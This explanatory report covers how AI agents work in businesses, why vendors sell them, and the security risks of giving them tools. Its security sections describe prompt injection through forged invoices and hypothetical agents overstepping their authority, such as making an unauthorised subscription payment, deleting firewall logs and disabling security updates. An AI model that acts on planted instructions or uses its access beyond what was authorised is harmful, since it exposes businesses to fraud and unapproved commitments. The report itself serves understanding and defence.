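# AI agents in business and the security risks of giving them tools

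## What an AI agent is and what a business gives it access to

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that acts through software tools. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent can also read a mailbox, look up a customer, change a record or send a payment, and it picks the next step itself. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork such as supplier invoices.

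The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers. Most definitions include a model, some tools and a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes that an agent works out for itself how to reach the user's goal, whereas a script follows steps fixed beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, adds that agents take on loosely specified objectives and make long-term plans. Much of the appeal of agents is that a company does not have to spell out the steps in advance, but this also creates risk because the company cannot check those steps before the agent takes them.

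### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent that processes supplier invoices goes through the same steps.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. This is one long text containing the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the task, in this case a new email with a PDF invoice attached.
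2. The model takes in the prompt and produces a response. The response is either a final message or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a function, such as searching the supplier list for the name on the invoice.
3. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result, say the supplier's number and past invoices, to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
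5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, for example a note that the invoice is ready for review.

The model never touches the accounts directly. It writes requests and the harness carries them out, so a check between the two can block a request. The prompt also grows with every cycle. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message, which could fill the model's context window (the limit on how much text it can handle at once). Codex deals with this by replacing the history with a shorter version. More importantly for security, a line from a supplier's PDF ends up in the same prompt as the company's own instructions.

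Microsoft sells an agent of this sort for its accounting system, Business Central. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent watches a mailbox, imports each PDF attachment, sends it to a separate service that extracts the text, looks for the supplier in the company's records, suggests how to book each line and prepares a draft invoice. It navigates the accounting system's pages much as a clerk would, using captions and tooltips, and when an error message appears it can adjust the entry and try again. The model chooses each step based on what is on the page at the time, rather than following a sequence hardcoded by Microsoft.

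### The parts of a deployment and who controls them

The *base model* is the released language model without tools. (Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a model before fine-tuning.) A *deployment* is that model together with the instructions, harness, tools, credentials, data and human checks that one organisation puts around it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and place of execution. The harness does not itself isolate anything. For example, Codex's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a customer adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own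 limits, as Bolin explains. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) also separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and websites in which the agent works, and from the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets it.

An agent's credentials determine what its tools can access. The Payables Agent has its own user account in the accounting system, and Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* lists a default set of permissions that covers only what invoice processing needs. Customers cannot edit that set, but they can edit a copy of it and give the agent additional permissions, so two companies can run the same product with very different access. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch.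 An attacker who then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's name.

| Part | In the invoice case | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Interprets the invoice and picks the next step | The model developer trains it; the platform provider or the customer selects it |
| Harness | Assembles prompts and runs tool calls | The platform provider in a hosted product; the customer if it runs its own agent |
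| Tools | Mailbox, text extraction, supplier search, draft entry | Platform providers and other software firms build them; the customer decides which to connect |
| Credentials | The agent's user account and its permissions | The customer grants them; a platform that stores them must protect them |
| Data | Supplier records, past invoices, incoming email | The customer, although outsiders write the email |
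| Human checks | Review of new suppliers and draft invoices | The customer, within the options the product offers |

The division of responsibility depends on the product. When a customer runs the agent on its own infrastructure, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider only answers the model queries. When a provider hosts the agent, the provider takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service, but the customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can see, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI maintains that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in that view, and contracts or courts may divide liability differently.

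A model developer sees little of what its customers build. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's researchers have no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and that they cannot tell whether someone later reviews the output. The customer knows its own approvals and accounts but did not train the model.

### An employee, a program and an agent

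An example in OpenAI's guide shows why companies cannot simply manage agents as they manage staff or ordinary software. An invoice process encounters a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. Invoice processing will stop without it.

An employee recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and passes it to someone with the authority to sign. A conventional program stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing would help it finish its job, and try to pay. If the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every technical check, and the company has entered into a contract that nobody authorised.

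This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often an agent would make this choice. It also presents the employee favorably, since people sometimes renew things they shouldn't too. The agent was allowed to use the payment system but not to take on new obligations, and the problem is that the software could check only the first permission. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the particular task and require separate approval for any new commitment.

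### Attacks, harmful requests and mistakes

Unlike the renewal example, *prompt injection* involves an attacker, who supplies text so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, a user types the malicious text into the system to override its instructions and safeguards. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool. For example, a forged invoice could contain an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details. The sender doesn't need an account at the company and can send the invoice to any address that the agent reads.

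The weakness comes from the way models handle text. Developers can label parts of a prompt as instructions or data, and can train a model to give priority to the instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such methods as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. The centre proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who does not. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an agent can do more damage, especially if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

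Microsoft evidently expects such attempts. Its *FAQ for Payables Agent* mentions tests with malicious invoice content but gives no results. The company also recommends keeping the agent's mailbox internal, so that suppliers send invoices to employees, who have a chance to spot fraud before forwarding them to the agent.

A harmful request can also come from the agent's own user, with no outsider or hidden text involved. The six agencies give the hypothetical example of a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the insider's own permissions would not. This differs only slightly from direct injection, in which the user has to override the agent's instructions rather than just ask.

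An agent can also make a plain mistake, carrying out a harmless request in a way the user did not want, as with the renewal. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. An attack, a harmful request and a mistake can look alike in the company's ledger or logs, but they require different evidence, because a test with planted instructions shows little about how an agent behaves when everyone means well.

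Criminals' use of agents as tools for attacking other people's systems is a different problem.

### Levels of autonomy

How much damage any of these can do depends partly on how many consequential steps the agent can take before a person or an independent check must decide. That is the agent's autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out five levels, which they name after the role left to the user. For an invoice agent the levels might look like this:

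- **Operator.** A clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent for help with particular steps, such as pulling out the total.
- **Collaborator.** The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences along the way.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the clerk only when it cannot continue, or when an action needs a signature.
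- **Observer.** The agent books and pays invoices unattended. The clerk can read the log and press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

Scales of this kind predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to rate agents that companies build for themselves, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Comparing scales requires checking whether the labels describe the user's role or the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sets the five levels beside another scale on which "consultant" refers to the AI instead of the user.

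Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capabilities and from what its tools can reach. A business therefore sets an agent's autonomy separately from its access. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator is highly autonomous and can do very little. An agent that has access to every system in the company but must ask before each action has little autonomy and can do a great deal once approved.

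Microsoft's product is near the approver level. It prepares drafts and, according to the FAQ, never posts an invoice without a person's approval. When the agent creates a new supplier, the accounting system marks the record as blocked, and no invoice from that supplier can go through until someone lifts the block. The agent also asks when it is unsure which supplier an invoice came from, but that stop depends on the model detecting that it is unsure. The six agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Microsoft's pages are not fully consistent about when it does. The FAQ says a person must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, while the overview says the review depends on the customer's settings and the agent's confidence, and that some steps should become optional in time.

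Users also tend to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's researchers found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching the agent work.

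The same study covered almost a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best treated as an upper limit. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where tests catch many errors before they cause harm, and a few percent at most came from finance, so the figures are of little use for judging agents that handle invoices. They date from late 2025 and early 2026.

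### The same model, alone and in a deployment

A buyer can assess an agent's risk by looking at the base model or at the deployment. Testers of a base model examine the text it produces to see whether it misreads an invoice, follows a planted instruction or agrees to a harmful request. Assessing the deployment means working out how these failures affect the company's money, data and systems when the same model has a mailbox and a user account.

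In the forged invoice example, a chatbot misled by the planted line writes a wrong sentence, which the person reading it may notice. An agent that can edit supplier records changes the bank details, and the next payment goes to the thief. If the agent can only write drafts, the wrong details go to a supervisor, who may or may not check them closely. The model makes the same error each time, but the possible harm differs. Security specialists use the term "blast radius" for the harm that is still possible after all enforced limits are applied.

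The harness around a model can also change what the model does. Liu cites an older demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of coding problems when it answered directly and 95.1% inside an agent loop. That result concerns ability, and harmful behaviour need not change in the same way. But it does show that a model's score when tested alone may not hold when the same model runs inside an agent, and Liu concludes that evaluators should assess the model and harness together.

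The six agencies similarly distinguish between the weaknesses an agent inherits from its model and those that come with each added tool, data source and privilege. To measure the second group, a researcher has to keep the model the same and change the tools, data sources and privileges. Comparing a careful deployment of one model with a careless deployment of another cannot show which group of weaknesses accounts for a difference in results.

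## Why technology companies sell agents to businesses, and what buyers report

The tools and privileges that make an agent riskier also make it worth buying. An agent that can only read an invoice saves a clerk some typing, but a business will pay far more for one that could take over much of the clerk's job by matching the invoice to an order, recording it and paying it.

### Agents as workers

Sellers increasingly describe agents as colleagues. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, calls them "Virtual Collaborators". *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the definition of these as AI systems that "work alongside humans to perform complex, multi-step work". The main product of this kind for office workers is Claude Cowork, which reads files, moves between applications and carries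 out whole tasks while hiding the underlying code. *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also began to offer Claude as a visible teammate in video calls.

Other companies use similar language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. That month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, predicted that companies' IT departments would become HR departments for agents. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, markets its agents as "digital labor". Microsoft's *Work Trend Index* for 2025 predicted that every employee would become an "agent boss". In October 2025, Google launched Gemini Enterprise as a single place for employees to find, build and run agents.

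Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to compare them with staff, because most businesses spend much more on wages than on software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, covered a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic planned to put its total addressable market at more than $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale, and Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that professional investors would treat it more as a mission statement than as a forecast.

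The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the sales pitch. Businesses buy agents partly because they expect them to cost less than people. If an agent does a job for a tenth of the wage, the market for agents in that job is a tenth of the wage bill, unless the lower price creates a lot of new demand.

Warnings about job losses can also help sell agents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* treats this as a sales pitch as well as a warning, since a product that can replace so many workers must be valuable. Amodei may still be right, but his forecast is not evidence that the product works.

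### How agents bring in money

Model developers charge businesses largely by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable general model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Rereading text the system has recently stored costs $0.20 per million tokens.

An agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot because the harness sends the growing prompt back to the model after every tool call. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a 1,000-token question and gets a 500-token answer. At these prices, the exchange costs just under 3 cents. Now suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt and makes 50 tool calls, writing 300 tokens each time it responds and adding 1,000 tokens to the prompt with every cycle. By the end, the model has read about 1.5 million tokens, most of them repeats. If the system charges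 the discounted rate for all the repeats, the task costs about $1.35, nearly 50 times as much as the chat. Without that discount, it costs almost $13.

At $1.35, the agent may still be cheap compared with half an hour of a clerk's time. At that price, one employee who assigns tasks to agents can bring the seller more revenue than dozens who ask questions. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that handle parts of a task for a lead agent. Nvidia also profits, because processing the tokens requires chips.

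Software companies have traditionally charged by the seat, a fixed fee for each employee who uses the product. This works poorly for a seller whose product reduces the number of employees. Salesforce launched its agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation and added a price of 10 cents per action the following year. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects sellers to move towards charging for each completed task.

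The choice between pricing by use and pricing by outcome matters because agents often fail. Under pricing by use, the customer pays for every failed attempt, and the seller earns more from an agent that takes unnecessary steps than from an efficient one. Under pricing by outcome, the seller pays for the failures, but someone has to define what counts as a completed task, and a customer-service agent might close a complaint without solving it.

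Competition limits how far sellers can exploit any of this. Anthropic cut its token prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so it needs to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same amount. Rijo also quotes the company's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than its predecessor. Usage may grow enough to make up for cuts like these. At Vercel, which helps developers build websites and resells access to models, token volume rose 59% and spending rose 37% in the July data that Morningstar cites.

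Human supervision also slows work down. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. A buyer who removes an approval step gets the work sooner, and a seller paid by the token gets more usage. Both have a financial reason to give agents more autonomy, even if no one has shown that the approval step was unnecessary.

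### Revenue and losses

Businesses are paying for AI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended filing cited in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the money came from token consumption and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026).

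Anthropic's reported loss varies widely by measure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion. But $94 billion of that loss is an accounting charge related to financing agreements, which rose as the company became more valuable. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $1.26 billion over the same period, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, and the quarter also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

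Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That fairly describes the first half but is a weaker guide to the future, because Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. To meet commitments of that size, Anthropic needs its customers to hand over much more work to its AI.

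OpenAI has larger operating losses and has recently grown little. It ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders said customers had not increased their spending. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data, so the figure is partly a projection and is not directly comparable with Anthropic's quarterly sales.

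None of these totals separates agents from chatbots. Customers may use the tokens they buy for either, and OpenAI also sells advertising and consumer subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and Sacra calculates that they supplied 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Rijo reports that users of Claude's enterprise product who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Their employers would probably be spending more if agents were already doing a large part of these people's jobs.

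### How much paid work agents can finish

The *Remote Labor Index* tests more directly whether agents can do a worker's job. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each.

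An agent must complete an entire project, and human evaluators compare its result with a paid professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* treated this as a reality check on the promise of automation, which was reasonable at the time. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder gives 16.1%). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

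| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | UNU |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
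| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The percentages put GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 one project apart, which is not a meaningful difference. They also imply a rise from 6 projects to 99, which is far too large to be chance. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because the Center for AI Safety also used stronger software around the models for its 2026 update.

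An agent that scores 41.3% would save a business less than 41.3% of its costs, because someone has to check which projects went wrong. Suppose a company tries an agent first on every $600 project, spends $20 on tokens and $100 on checking the result, and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. At an automation rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $705, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, it costs about $472. The break-even point under these assumptions is 20%. An agent can therefore become worthwhile quite suddenly, which may explain some of the disagreement between people who tried agents at different times. The saving also depends on the checker catching every failure.

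The index leaves out much of what businesses want agents for. Its projects are self-contained, so an agent does not have to deal with colleagues, conflicting instructions or a company's old accounting system. It also measures the quality of finished work, not security. An agent could produce an excellent animation and still follow an instruction planted in a supplier's email. In Anthropic's comparison, scores were somewhat higher on AutomationBench, a separate test of business workflows, but about half of the work still fell short, with Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

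### What buyers get for their money

Official statistics cover AI in general better than they cover agents. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Those figures include tools such as speech recognition and text analysis, so the share using agents must be smaller. Eurostat has the advantage of sampling from the whole population of businesses and not selling AI.

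In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 *State of AI* survey of almost 2,000 people in 105 countries, 23% said their organisations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with agents. No more than 10% were scaling one up in any single function, such as IT or marketing. Only 39% said AI of any kind had affected company-wide earnings, and most of those put the effect below 5%. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, when the best agents could complete very few of the freelance projects described above, so it is a poor guide to returns at the end of 2026. The earnings figures are also respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI.

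Anthropic has published more recent evidence from its own offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing enthusiastic users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. It does not fully isolate the tools' effect, since employees also gain experience and may adopt a tool just when they have more work that suits it.

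More output does not always mean more value, so a business that counts only the documents or lines of code its agents produce will overstate the gain. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

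People who think the promotion has run ahead of the evidence can point to these costs, the low spending of office users who don't code, and OpenAI's flat revenue. They can add that the $30 trillion market estimate assumes success in occupations where nobody has measured it. Those who think the gains are real can point to customers who pay by use and could stop at any time, yet increased Anthropic's revenue twelvefold in a year. They can also cite the rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index and the results for individual employees at Anthropic.

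The second group has the better case on software development, where companies can test what agents produce and have bought a lot of it. The evidence for general office work is thinner and comes mostly from sellers. Revenue shows that customers expect a benefit, or are at least willing to pay to find out, but not how many of them got one. The most useful evidence would be a trial in which a company gave agents to randomly chosen teams and measured the cost of supervising the agents and fixing their mistakes, along with the output.

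### Forecasts of adoption and cancelled projects

Gartner, a research and advisory company, has forecast both many cancelled agent projects and rapid adoption of agents. In June 2025 it predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors sold genuine agents. In the same announcement it predicted that a third of business applications would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later it forecast that 40% would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026.

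These predictions are compatible, because software vendors can add agents to their products while many customers abandon the projects they built themselves. The 2026 forecast could also come true without much change in how people work, since it counts applications that contain an agent even if nobody switches it on. Checking the forecast would require a count of applications and a firm definition of an agent, and Gartner's own complaint about relabelling suggests that the result would depend heavily on the definition.

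The cancellation forecast has another year to run, but it is often repeated as if 40% of projects had already failed. Gartner published it with a poll of 3,412 attendees of one of its webinars in January 2025, in which 19% reported significant investment in agents and 42% reported more cautious investment. The poll did not measure cancellations, and people who attend a webinar on the subject are not typical of businesses. Cancellations are also hard to count, because companies seldom announce that they have dropped a project. Some are a sign of good management, since a cheap trial can show early that a project is not worth continuing.

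### Security as a barrier to adoption

Poor risk controls are one of Gartner's three reasons for cancellation, and many specialists agree that security is holding agents back. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments on the security of AI agents. NIST published an analysis of the replies as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents pose new security threats and that concern about these threats is a barrier to adoption. They also agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

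The agreement is evidence of expert opinion, but it does not show what share of businesses have delayed a purchase. Anyone could reply, and those who did had a reason to. NIST (2026) also pointed respondents towards this answer by warning in the request's summary that unchecked security risks could "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations".

Sellers also replied, including Anthropic, which described in its submission its research on prompt injection and on attacks that corrupt an agent's stored memory or tamper with its tools, as well as its approval and permission features. A seller that admits these dangers is more credible than one that denies them, though it would also benefit from government guidance that matches the controls it already offers.

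The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, predicted in its reply, *Agent Security RFI*, that without mature security frameworks adoption would either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forced a disruptive correction. Businesses may be doing both at once. For example, a bank's security department can block an agent for months while its programmers run one on their laptops.

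### Surveys of readiness and suspected incidents

In 2025, SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published a survey of 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities. Of these, 82% said their organisations used AI agents. 80% said agents had taken unintended actions, including accessing systems they were not supposed to use and sharing sensitive data, and 23% said someone had tricked an agent into revealing credentials.

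SailPoint's 82% is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's figures from the same year, in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents, or with Eurostat's 20% for AI of any kind. The surveys covered different people. SailPoint asked security staff, who tend to work for larger organisations, while Eurostat included firms with as few as ten workers. Respondents probably also understood "agent" differently. One might count a chatbot that searches company documents, while another might count only a system that can change records without asking for approval.

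Gravitee, which sells software for managing the connections between programs, reported that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving AI agents in the past year. Some of the suspected incidents will have been false alarms, and an agent that opened the wrong folder could count the same as one that sent customer records to a thief.

The 88% figure counts firms with at least one incident, so even if every one of those incidents were real, it would not measure the risk of using a single agent. A firm with many agents has many chances to have an incident. If a company runs 100 agents, and each has an independent 2% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 87%. Estimating the risk per agent requires data on how many agents each firm runs and for how long.

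To calculate an incident rate, researchers need a clear definition of an incident, a count of confirmed cases, a measure of exposure, such as the number of agents or tasks, and a sample that resembles the businesses they want to study. To show that agents add risk, they would also have to compare agents with the employees or ordinary software that did the same work before, since those also make mistakes such as opening the wrong folder.

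Vendors benefit from alarming figures, but that does not prove that the true incident rate is lower. A company that keeps no record of its agents' actions may miss incidents, while a more careful company reports many small ones and looks worse as a result. Documented incidents show that agents can cause serious harm, but not how often they do.

Survey answers about preparedness are easier to interpret than answers about incidents, because a respondent can more easily check whether a policy exists than whether an incident went unnoticed. In SailPoint's survey, only 44% said their organisations had policies for securing agents, about half the share that used agents. But a written policy may not stop a tool call. To find out whether it is prepared, a company has to try the forbidden action and see whether its systems block it.

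## How tools and autonomy add to risk, in theory

A company needs some idea of how agents fail before it can decide which forbidden actions to try. Much of the theory starts from the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the problem as a formula. A developer writes a prompt *p*, the software appends data *d*, and the model computes F(p || d), where || means joining the two texts end to end. For an invoice agent, *p* might tell the model to extract the bank details, and *d* is whatever the supplier sent. Nothing in this operation prevents *d* from also containing instructions.

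Telephone companies once had the same problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that AT&T's network in the 1960s sent its commands down the same channel as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. A plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained as long as commands and voices shared a channel.

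In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a program can prevent this by setting the structure of a query before adding the user's input, so that the database never reads the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values, which natural language lacks. For example, the same sentence, "Please pay this into our new account", is an instruction if a manager writes it but only information if a stranger does.

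Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction outside the prompt, because agents need to follow some of them. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message that asks for a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored the request could not finish its task.

Developers label each piece of text with a role, such as user or tool output, but the labels have less effect than one might expect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages with different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label, and then tested them on a conversation about gardening. The probes gave passages written in the style of a model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, both under the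 correct labels and when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. In separate agent tests, attacks succeeded more often when the probes showed more role confusion.

Better training may shrink the problem, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot guarantee a cure. They ask how well any test could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

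½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best test is wrong 5% of the time. The representations of single words certainly overlap, since "pay" has the same one in an instruction and in an invoice. For representations deeper in the model, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it.

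Their result also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, since it applies equally to a model that fails once in ten attacks and to one that fails once in a billion. It doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls, or models with separation built into their design, which *ASIDE* (2025) attempts.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could do what an attacker wants. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The added sentence is a claim, not an instruction, and the agent has to decide whether to rely on it. If the agent cannot check the claim, and true claims look exactly like false ones, it must act on both with the same probability. An agent that pays 90% of such requests then pays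 90% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. Reducing the share of fraudulent requests it pays increases the share of genuine requests it refuses by the same number of percentage points.

A clerk who could not contact the department head would face the same trade-off. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, and a company can often add a check, such as recording approvals in a system that outsiders cannot write to.

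### The confused deputy

If an agent has a payment tool, a false claim can lead it to transfer money. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation rather than content.

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

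Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and a token from the user for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not have caused the damage.

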